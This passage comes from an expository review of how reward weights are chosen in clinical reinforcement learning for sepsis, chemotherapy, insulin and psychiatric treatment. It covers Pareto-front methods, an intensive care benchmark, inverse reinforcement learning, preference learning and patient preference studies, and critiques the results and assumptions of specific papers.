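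A simulation in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* compared the set-valued rule with weighted sums for patients with different preferences. When the two outcomes conflicted for only 10% of patients, a weighted sum did well unless its weights were badly wrong. When they conflicted for 45% or 80%, slightly wrong weights could do almost as much harm as always picking the worse treatment from the recommended set. Results under the set-valued rule were fairly stable if doctors picked the better treatment from the set 75% of the time.

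The doctor's 75% accuracy is an assumption, and it explains much of the stability. When most patients face a conflict, the rule usually returns both treatments, so the result depends on the doctor. In the simulation, the rule's advantage over an equally accurate doctor working without it shrank toward zero as clear-cut cases became rarer. The rule helped most when 80% of patients had one clearly better treatment. In that case, even a doctor who always made the worst choice from the recommended sets did better than one who chose correctly 75% of the time without the rule.

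With two decisions in a row, no one knows when the first is made which of the allowed treatments the doctor will pick at the second. Laber and colleagues therefore keep a first treatment if it would be a good option under at least one of those later choices. This preserves choice, but the recommendations may become too broad to be useful.

Ranking the outcomes is another way to avoid weights. *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (2024) describes the "win ratio", which compares two patients on the most important outcome first and moves to the next only if the first doesn't produce a winner. The paper warns that it is nearly impossible to foresee how the choice of a combined outcome will affect the treatment strategy.

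### What a weighted sum can miss

Trying every weight still doesn't reveal every reasonable treatment. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, give an example with four treatments, scored on two outcomes:

| Treatment | First outcome | Second outcome | Best for some weight? | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
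| 2 | 9 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 4.9 | 4.9 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | No | No |

Treatment 3 is on the Pareto front because no other treatment is better on one outcome without being worse on the other. Its weighted total is 4.9 whatever the weights. With equal weights, treatments 1 and 2 both total 5, and with any other weights one of them totals more. A weighted sum therefore never selects treatment 3, the moderate option, although many patients might want it.

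Allowing a policy to choose at random closes the gap only on average. Giving treatment 1 to half the patients and treatment 2 to the other half produces an average of 5 on both outcomes, which beats treatment 3, but each patient gets an excellent result on one outcome and a terrible one on the other. A doctor who wants a moderate result for an individual patient needs a deterministic policy, one that always gives the same treatment in the same situation.

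Such policies are harder to find. In *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2020) proved that deciding whether a deterministic policy can reach a given combination of results is NP-complete, even with two outcomes. No known method is therefore fast for every large problem, although their experiments solved some cases.

Lizotte and Laber search for treatments on the Pareto front directly, without assuming a weighted sum. Their method also lets patients change their preferences between decisions. The earlier method assumed the same $d$ at every decision, but a patient who has lived with a drug's side effects may weigh them differently when choosing the next drug.

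Lizotte and Laber would sometimes also offer treatment 4, which is only slightly worse than treatment 3 and might be cheaper or suit a patient who is allergic to treatment 3. Their rule, much like the set-valued rule, requires a meaningful difference before ruling a treatment out. Over long sequences, such comparisons don't produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a difference of at least 5 points is significant on both outcomes. If A beats B by 5 on one outcome and loses by 4 on the other, and B compares with C in the same way, then A clearly beats B and B clearly beats C. But A beats C by 10 on one outcome and loses by 8 on the other, so both differences are significant and the outcomes conflict. They therefore had to modify the rule for sequences with more than two decisions.

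### Changing the weights after training

A doctor who changes the weights at the bedside needs a good new recommendation quickly. Some programs learn a simplified model of the patient and use it to plan treatment. If a program learned its model under one set of weights, the model may leave out whatever didn't matter under them. For example, a program trained mainly to shrink a tumor could have a poor model of how drug levels build up.

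Sharma, Gottesman and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, trained the patient model to work across a range of weights. Doctors supply only the range they consider reasonable, and the method treats all weights within it as equally likely. In a simulator of slow-growing brain tumors, the model's plans shrank tumors by about 35% when limited to four to six doses, compared with 20% for plans from a model trained on one set of weights. With more doses allowed, both models' plans shrank tumors by about 50%. The most flexible version lost about 5% of the reward under the original weights.

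Because the tumor model was simple, the program could plan for new weights in less than a second, while a neural network needed about an hour of training. The method also worked on an HIV simulator with four goals: less virus, a stronger immune response and less of each of two drug types. In both experiments, the program had unlimited access to a simulator during training, which most sepsis researchers don't have.

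### An intensive care benchmark

In *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, Bansal and Sharma (2025) compared three adjustable methods with three fixed ones on records from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database behind most of the sepsis studies. The two goals were survival and a short stay. The adjustable methods took the weights on these goals as an input, so a doctor could change them without retraining. One fixed method copied doctors' decisions, and the other two, conservative Q-learning and a double deep Q-network, learned from a reward that weighted both goals equally.

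The researchers scored all six at eleven weightings, from length of stay alone to survival alone, using weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. They favor a decision transformer, an adjustable method that treats a patient's course as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. These are some of the results, with the widths of the confidence intervals in parentheses for importance sampling:

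| Method and estimate | Length of stay only | Equal weights | Survival only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer, importance sampling | 0.909 (0.015) | 0.881 (0.270) | 0.913 (0.621) |
| Decision transformer, fitted Q | 0.588 | 0.575 | 0.529 |
| Copying doctors, importance sampling | 0.904 (0.005) | 0.475 (0.393) | 0.045 (0.824) |
| Copying doctors, fitted Q | 0.601 | 0.565 | 0.529 |
| Conservative Q-learning, importance sampling | 0.883 (0.022) | 0.883 (0.006) | 0.883 (0.005) |
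| Conservative Q-learning, fitted Q | 0.590 | 0.546 | 0.502 |
| Double deep Q-network, importance sampling | 0.664 (0.002) | 0.664 (0.032) | 0.664 (0.002) |
| Double deep Q-network, fitted Q | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.574 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that the decision transformer is more flexible than the fixed methods, but the evidence for this is weak. When survival has at least 60% of the weight, the transformer scores highest on importance sampling, but it beats conservative Q-learning by at most 0.03, and the intervals are 0.27 to 0.77 wide. On fitted Q-evaluation, the fixed double deep Q-network does best at the three highest survival weights, where a doctor would most want an adjustable policy to help. When survival has all the weight, the transformer scores the same as a policy that copies doctors.

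The importance sampling scores also look odd. Each Q-learning method has the same score at all eleven weightings, which would require its estimates for survival and length of stay to match to three decimal places. Bansal and Sharma attribute the flat scores to training with fixed weights, but a fixed policy's score should still change with the weights unless the policy does equally well on both goals. Copying doctors is also a fixed policy, and its score does change, falling steadily from 0.904 to 0.045. But fitted Q-evaluation puts the same policy's survival score at 0.529, so at least one of the two estimates must be far off.

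The benchmark reports only the weighted total at each setting, without separate estimates for deaths and days in intensive care. Readers therefore can't tell whether moving the weight toward survival saved any patients or how many extra days it took. The paper also doesn't give the reward formulas, the number of patients or the treatments the policies could choose.

### Is a short stay good for the patient?

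Bansal and Sharma describe length of stay as a burden on hospital resources. A short stay can also be good for patients, who usually want to go home and can catch infections in hospital. But a stay can be short because the patient recovered, was discharged too early or died.

Suppose survival scores 1 and death 0, and the score for length of stay falls evenly from 1 for no days to 0 for 30 days. A patient who dies on day 2 scores 0 for survival and 0.93 for length of stay, while one who goes home on day 30 scores 1 for survival and 0 for length of stay. If survival has less than about 48% of the weight, the patient who died gets the higher total. A measure such as days alive and at home in the first 90 days would avoid this, because early death could never improve it.

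If the reward penalizes length of stay in order to free beds, the benefit goes to other patients. That can be a legitimate aim when intensive care is full. But the adjustable weight then trades one patient's chance of survival against other people's access to care, and presenting it as that patient's preference would be misleading. A hospital could separate the two decisions by letting patients or their representatives choose among medical outcomes and setting its own rules on beds openly.

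### Choosing from an uncertain front in an emergency

The Pareto front shows estimated outcomes, which are least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely use. A rarely used dose that looks good by chance could appear on the front and exclude better treatments, so a doctor should see how many patients each estimate is based on.

In the benchmark, the intervals around the estimates for the adjustable methods widened sharply as the weight on survival increased. Rare treatments can't be the only reason, because the intervals for copying doctors' decisions widened too.

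*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* used records of urinary tract infections that show how each available treatment would have worked for each patient, although doctors didn't have this information when they chose. Researchers could therefore build policies for different trade-offs between effectiveness and side effects without guessing the results of treatments that patients never received. No test shows how a patient in septic shock would have done on a different dose.

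Even with a reliable front, someone has to choose a point on it. In schizophrenia, a doctor and patient can discuss a table like the one from CATIE over several visits. In septic shock, a program may recommend a new dose every hour, doctors may have only minutes to act, and the patient is often unable to speak. A default weight would save time, but if doctors never change it, the policy works the same way as one with fixed weights.

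It is a better use of the time to ask about the weights only when the answer could change the treatment. Doctors could agree on a reasonable range of weights in advance, and the program could check whether the best treatment changes within it. For treatments A and B, a range from 0.5 to 0.7 always leads to B, so nobody needs to settle the exact weight. A range from 0.3 to 0.5 includes 0.43, where the best treatment switches, so the doctor would need to choose. Lizotte and colleagues suggest that the treatments perform about equally well near such a switch, so cost or convenience could decide. That is true of the weighted totals, but the treatments would still feel very different to the patient, because A scores 0.8 and 0.2 while B scores 0.5 and 0.6.

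## Who chooses the weights

A doctor in a hurry will usually accept a program's default weights, so whoever sets them decides part of the treatment. In the sepsis, chemotherapy and insulin studies, the researchers nearly always set the weights. The table lists their stated reasons. "None described" means that the published account doesn't mention patients, though some may have been consulted.

| Reward | Who set the weights | Stated ground | Patients' part |
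|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis** | | | |
| AI Clinician | Its developers | Survival is what matters to patients, and substitutes have done badly in trials | None described |
| AI Clinician with a safety penalty | Researchers, after consulting expert clinicians | Hazards from clinicians and the literature, size of penalty from trial and error | None described |
| Raghu and colleagues | Researchers | Tried several sets; smaller rewards should not eclipse survival | None described |
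| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | Researchers | Tried several sets; no reason given for the final one | None described |
| Zou and colleagues | Researchers | To keep doses within limits; weights not explained | None described |
| **Chemotherapy** | | | |
| Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng | Researchers | Survival is the main outcome of most large cancer trials; sizes not derived from evidence | None described |
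| Yauney and Shah | Researchers | Initial experiments | None described |
| Maier and colleagues | Researchers | An immediate danger outweighs a later survival benefit; sizes not explained | None described |
| Kidane and colleagues | Earlier researchers | Studies of similar equations | None described |
| **Insulin** | | | |
| Kovatchev risk | Kovatchev and colleagues | An assumption that 70 and 180 mg/dL are about equally risky | None described |
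| Zhu and colleagues | Researchers | Trial and error, aiming for more time in range and fewer lows | None described |
| GUIDE | Earlier researchers | Slopes from a glucose-forecasting model | None described |

Researchers also reuse weights from earlier papers. According to *medR*, no guidelines exist for designing clinical rewards, so a published formula is a convenient place to start. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* compares its method with a reward based on SOFA and lactate, and cites four earlier studies for the formula. Repeated use can make a set of weights look established even if nobody has checked them against harm to patients.

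### Tuning until the policy looks sensible

For five of the twelve rewards in the table, designers set the weights at least partly by trial and error. Some tuning is hard to avoid because, as Riachi and colleagues observe, a designer can state a goal but can't always tell whether a program trained on a given reward will reach it. However, a designer who stops tuning has chosen between outcomes, and the final weights don't show what that choice was.

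Suppose a designer tries three penalties for low glucose. The mildest gives a policy with 75% of time in range and 2% below it. The middle one gives 72% and 1%, and the harshest gives 66% and 0.5%. The designer keeps the middle one because it looks sensible. Compared with the mildest, it gives up 3 points of time in range to avoid 1 point of lows, so the choice implies that an hour of low glucose is at least as bad as losing three hours in range. Compared with the harshest, it keeps 6 more points of time in range but adds half a point of lows, so an hour of low glucose can't be worse than losing twelve. A doctor could dispute these bounds, but the paper would normally report only the chosen penalty.

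The best evidence on how often designers tune reward weights by trial and error comes from self-driving cars. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and wrote to the researchers behind some of them. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward this way until the program drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that weights tuned to one learning method and one length of training may produce behavior the designer never saw when the method changes or training runs longer.

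They accept tuning when a designer adjusts shaping terms that are separate from the true reward, or corrects the reward after a policy's behavior reveals something about the goal itself. In medicine, the behavior may instead reveal a fault outside the reward. In *Trajectory Inspection*, clinicians looked for surprising recommendations from a sepsis model and compared the predicted courses with what had happened to the patients. The model was biased toward discharge and predicted that some patients would go home while still on vasopressors. It also favored high vasopressor doses, possibly because it had few examples of them. Raising the drug penalty until the high doses disappeared would have left the faulty patient model in place.

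Knox and colleagues also propose a test that needs no training. Choose a safe default, a risky action that succeeds and the same action when it fails. Then find the chance of success $p$ at which the reward is indifferent between the default and the risk:

$$G(\text{default})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{failure})$$

For a self-driving car, the default is to stay parked and the failure is a crash. Of the nine rewards the researchers could test, seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked. Even the most cautious of the nine scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often per kilometer as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

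The same test works on the chemotherapy points of Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng. A patient whose tumor and toxicity hold steady for six months scores 0. Suppose a drug could either clear the tumor in the first month, for 15 points a month or 90 in total, or kill the patient in that month, for −60. Leaving out toxicity points, the options tie when $0=90p-60(1-p)$, or $p=0.4$. Under this reward, a 40% chance of clearing the tumor with a 60% risk of death within a month is therefore as good as six months of stable disease. Some patients with advanced cancer might agree to that trade, but they would presumably want to be consulted.

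Designers sometimes defend a mild penalty for disaster by arguing that a harsh one would teach the program to do nothing. Knox and colleagues reply that the true penalty should reflect the acceptable risk from the start. Designers can begin training with a smaller penalty and raise it as the policy improves.

In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup (2025) call reward design the bottleneck for clinical reinforcement learning. They want researchers to benchmark it, publish it and get credit for it as a contribution in its own right. Publication would help most if it included the rejected weights and the reasons for rejecting them. Benchmarks can show that one reward produces fewer deaths and another fewer days on dialysis, but anyone who ranks the two has to weigh deaths against dialysis again.

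### Inferring weights from doctors' decisions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain the decisions in the records. If doctors often accept extra fluid to avoid a vasopressor, for example, the method infers a large penalty for vasopressors. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) used it in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* to recover the goals behind decisions about sedation and about when to take patients off a ventilator. They learned from treatment courses they call "presumably optimal".

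That presumption matters because a doctor's decision depends on beliefs as well as values. Suppose that for every 100 patients treated, a drug prevents one death and causes five kidney injuries, and doctors don't use it. An analyst who knows the true effects concludes that they consider a death less than five times as bad as a kidney injury. But if the doctors believed that the drug prevented only one death per 500 patients, their choice would be consistent with any ratio up to 25. The records include doctors' decisions but not their beliefs, so an analyst using this method can mistake a medical error for a low value on life. A shortage of dialysis machines or a local habit can lead to the same wrong conclusion.

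In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) partly moved away from doctors' habits. Using records of 14,012 patients, they found that blood oxygen pressure and clotting time were the measurements most closely linked to death. They combined these with standard measures such as SOFA and used inverse reinforcement learning to set the weights. This brings in information that doctors may have overlooked. However, slow clotting may only be a sign of liver failure, in which case correcting it with a drug wouldn't repair the liver.

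Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, dropped the assumption that doctors are always right. In their model, the doctor aims for whatever is best for the patient and succeeds with some probability, which the method estimates together with the weights. In simulations with 100 patients and a true weight of 0.25, the average estimate was 0.25 when doctors chose correctly 80% of the time. At 60%, the average was 0.34, and individual estimates varied widely.

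They then studied antidepressants in bipolar disorder, where the drugs may relieve depression but have side effects and can trigger mania. These are the results for depression against side effects:

| Assumption about patients and doctors | Weight on depression | Estimated chance that the doctor chose the best treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights and same accuracy for every patient | 0.60 | 46% |
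| Same weights, accuracy varies | 0.10 | 47% |
| Weights and accuracy both vary (averages) | 0.38 | 49% |

With a weight of 0.60, a point on the depression scale counts 1.5 times as much as a point on the side-effect scale. With a weight of 0.10, a point on the side-effect scale counts nine times as much as a point on the depression scale. Both rows use the same records and differ only in how accurate they assume doctors are.

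The last column is a bigger problem. The doctors could only prescribe an antidepressant or not, so a figure below 50% means that they went against the supposed goal more often than they followed it. In the simplest version of the method, a rule that doctors break 54% of the time fits the data as well as one they follow 54% of the time. This makes it hard to accept the weights as the doctors' goals, let alone the patients'. The resulting treatment rules may still be useful, since all three had better estimated scores than usual care on both depression and side effects.

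Luckett and colleagues also let the weights depend on patients' characteristics, including race and insurance. If doctors prescribe less to uninsured patients because of the cost, the estimated weights could make these patients appear to care less about their depression. Most estimates for individual characteristics were too uncertain to interpret, but larger datasets wouldn't remove this risk.

More flexible models can describe doctors' goals better. In *Extracting Clinician's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chang, Adam and colleagues (2022) included in their model the outcomes that doctors might expect from each option. Their results matched several clinical guidelines that an earlier linear model had often contradicted. This is a good sign that the model captured doctors' goals, but it doesn't show whether patients would choose the same ones.

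### Learning from comparisons between courses of treatment

*Preference learning* builds the whole reward from comparisons like those used to repair the flawed insulin reward. It usually assumes that the chance of someone preferring course A to course B depends on the difference in their total rewards:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

If A's total is 2 points higher, the judge should prefer it 88% of the time. The program adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the recorded judgments.

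Xu, Kamra and Liu, in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on simulated cancer and sepsis patients. No doctor or patient compared anything. The researchers wrote down a goal in advance and a computer applied it to each pair of courses. Under one cancer goal, survival always beat death, a lower total of tumor size and toxicity decided between two survivors, and two deaths tied. The cancer patients received six monthly doses, with these results:

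| Method | Survival | Final tumor size plus toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed dose | 19.9% | 2.22 |
| Hand-set points for several outcomes | 18.8% | 2.28 |
| +1 for survival, −1 for death | 27.0% | 1.16 |
| Best weights from a systematic search | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| Comparisons on survival alone | 31.5% | 0.46 |
| Comparisons on survival, then side effects | 31.3% | 0.39 |

Comparisons based on survival alone express the same goal as the +1 and −1 rewards, so the improvement from 27.0% to 31.5% must come from easier learning, not a better goal. The lead over the best weights found by search is smaller than the variation between training runs with those weights. In sepsis, where the program decided when to filter the patient's blood, survival rose slightly and the number of procedures fell by 7% or 14%, depending on the version.

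Comparisons of this kind don't measure the most important number, the gap in reward between survival and severe toxicity. That gap determines how much added risk of death the program will accept to avoid toxicity. If the judge always prefers survival, a gap of 5 points fits every answer, and so does a gap of 50. When the answers never conflict, fitting the formula keeps widening the gap, so its final size depends on technical settings such as how long training lasts. To measure the gap, someone would have to compare risks, such as a 2% chance of death with severe toxicity and a 4% chance without it.

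VentPilot, the ventilator program described earlier, used the preferences of intensive care doctors. According to Nonalgorithmic, Lee and colleagues developed it with records of 3,002 adults and published it in October 2026. Specialists are good judges of whether a ventilator setting is safe, but they have no special authority on how much sedation or discomfort a patient should accept for a better chance of coming off the machine sooner. The commentary doesn't describe how the doctors gave their preferences, so it's unclear which of these judgments they made.

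In the 2026 sepsis method, a language model made the judgments. It read discharge summaries, in which doctors describe a patient's hospital stay, and scored each stay from 1 to 5:

1. death after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed;
2. death after a long and largely irreversible illness;
3. survival with severe unresolved complications;
4. survival with partial recovery;
5. survival with good recovery.

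The method turned differences in score into preferences between patients and learned a reward from 25,370 stays. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. The model's scores agreed with theirs almost as closely as the clinicians' scores agreed with one another (0.910 versus 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

However, the researchers wrote the scale, and some of its judgments are debatable. A slow death with persistent organ failure scores higher than a quick one, which makes sense as a rating of missed opportunities for treatment, but many patients would prefer the quick death. Any survival, even close to death, scores higher than any death. The method also aims for at least the same gap in reward between scores of 2 and 3 as between 4 and 5. If the learned reward made those gaps equal, moving one patient from partial to good recovery would count as much as saving another from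 death.

The researchers checked how patients' outcomes varied with how far their treatment differed from each policy's recommendations. Judged by deaths, the new policy looked about as good as one trained on survival alone. Following it more closely was more strongly linked with days free of organ support and with lower drug doses. These are only associations, but they suggest that the notes contain information about recovery that a reward based only on survival leaves out. But doctors write discharge summaries mainly for other doctors, so a patient's own view of the result may never appear in one.

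### Asking patients

Kosorok, Freeman and Leete point out in *Precision Medicine* (2021) that patients can't be expected to choose weights without special training, but that a questionnaire about familiar things can give indirect information. Butler, Laber and colleagues used this approach in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (2018) with data from CATIE, the schizophrenia trial behind the decision aid described earlier. They used nine of the ten yes-or-no questions that patients in the trial had answered about their attitudes to medication.

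A statistical model converts the answers into a hidden preference $h$ for each patient. The reward is then

$$U=\Phi(h)\,Y+\big(1-\Phi(h)\big)Z$$

where $Y$ and $Z$ are scores for the two outcomes, here symptom relief and freedom from side effects. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any $h$ into a weight between 0 and 1. A patient with $h=0$ weighs both outcomes equally. With $h=1$ the weight on $Y$ is 0.84, so $Y$ counts 5.3 times as much as $Z$.

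The rule based only on symptom relief tended to favor the newer drugs, and the rule based only on side effects tended to favor the older drug perphenazine. The rule that included patients' preferences fell between the two. Butler and colleagues also proved that, for a choice between two treatments, a weighted sum can reproduce the best decision under any reasonable way of combining the outcomes. The problem of a moderate treatment that no weighted sum would select can therefore arise only when there are at least three options.

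The questionnaire is better at ranking patients by how much they mind side effects than at measuring how much of one outcome they would trade for another. The step from $h$ to "5.3 times as much" comes from the formula. If $h$ follows a standard normal distribution, a common assumption in such models, the weights spread evenly from 0 to 1. The formula would then weight $Y$ at least three times as heavily as $Z$ for a quarter of patients, whatever they had answered. Preferences can also change during treatment. *Using Patient Preferences to Estimate Optimal Treatment Strategies for Competing Outcomes* (Butler, 2016) extended the method to several decisions in a row and updated each patient's preference according to how content the patient was with earlier results.

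A *discrete choice experiment* measures trade-offs more directly. People choose repeatedly between two imaginary treatments, and a model works out how much each feature affected their choices. Two such studies asked about the same features of HIV treatment. *Patient preferences for HIV/AIDS therapy* has answers from 214 patients, and *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy* has answers from 131 physicians. Dividing each weight by the one for the largest increase in life expectancy gives:

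| Feature of the treatment | Physicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in life expectancy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Long-term side effects unlikely | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| At most three tablets a day | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Less frequent diarrhea and nausea | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Disease not obvious to other people | 4.7 | 4.1 |

Physicians gave avoiding long-term side effects almost as much weight as longer life, while patients gave it a little over half as much weight as longer life. With groups of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups otherwise agreed closely, which is encouraging for rewards that rely on doctors' judgment. But both cared most about whether other people could see the disease, which a designer who started from laboratory measurements would probably never have included. The weights depend on the range of each feature in the experiment, so they don't mean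 that people would rather die than have a visible illness.

Patients can disagree with one another more than with their doctors. *Physical function and severe side effects matter most to patients with RA*, a study of rheumatoid arthritis, found that the risk of a severe side effect mattered most to 43% of patients. It mattered least of the four features to the other 57%, who put physical function first. None of the disease-related characteristics that the researchers tested predicted a patient's group, so a program couldn't infer it from that part of the medical record.

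*Patients' preferences*, a study of lung cancer treatment, converts trade-offs into equivalent amounts of time without the cancer getting worse. Reward designers could use the same units, since a doctor can discuss whether severe nausea is worth two more months of stable disease more easily than a penalty of −5. *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* (Bakoyannis, 2023) offers a way to use such answers. Its method learns treatment rules from trials that follow patients through the stages of a disease, and can account for how they weigh length of life against quality of life.

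### Common standards or individual weights

The arthritis study shows how using a single weight for all patients can go wrong. Suppose a drug gives 20 more patients in 100 good physical function and causes 5 more severe side effects. Suppose also that the 43% who fear side effects count one as ten times as bad as losing good function, while the other 57% count the two equally. The gain of 20 outweighs the larger group's loss of 5 but not the smaller group's loss of 50, so only the larger group should want the drug. The average weight is about 4.9, which makes the loss 24 and withholds the drug from everyone, including the 57% who should want it. A majority vote on the weight would give it to everyone, including the 43% who should refuse it. A short conversation with each patient could identify which group they belong to.

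Common standards still have advantages. A hospital can test one policy in a randomized trial, while a different policy for each set of weights would leave few patients to test each one. Doctors can also learn what to expect from a single policy and notice when it goes wrong. If weights vary, a patient may get less treatment because of a hurried answer, a doctor's guess or a relative's wishes, and a reviewer could not easily tell which. A published standard at least gives patients and doctors something specific to challenge.

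When patients have time to decide, as in schizophrenia or diabetes, a standard could be the starting point. It would set limits that rule out clearly dangerous doses and state the default trade-off between benefit and harm in clinical units. Patients could then change the trade-off within those limits. For example, a person with diabetes who lives alone could ask for fewer episodes of low blood glucose, and the program would show how much more high blood glucose to expect.

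Septic shock leaves little time to ask patients how they weigh survival against the harms of treatment, and a relative speaking for the patient may not know how the patient would feel about dialysis. Some people, such as those with a chronic illness or a planned operation, could answer a questionnaire in advance, but many patients with sepsis arrive without warning. Default weights are needed for these patients, and a research team's tuning is a poor source for them. A panel of intensive care doctors, former patients and relatives could compare realistic outcomes and risks and publish the range of weights it considers acceptable. Former patients know what recovery is like, but the panel would also need relatives of people who died, because a panel of survivors alone might make aggressive treatment look better than it is.

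Even carefully chosen default weights would fail some patients. When a family and doctors decide to stop life-prolonging treatment, the goal becomes comfort, which none of the sepsis rewards in the table includes. A hospital should then turn the program off for that patient instead of looking for the right weights.
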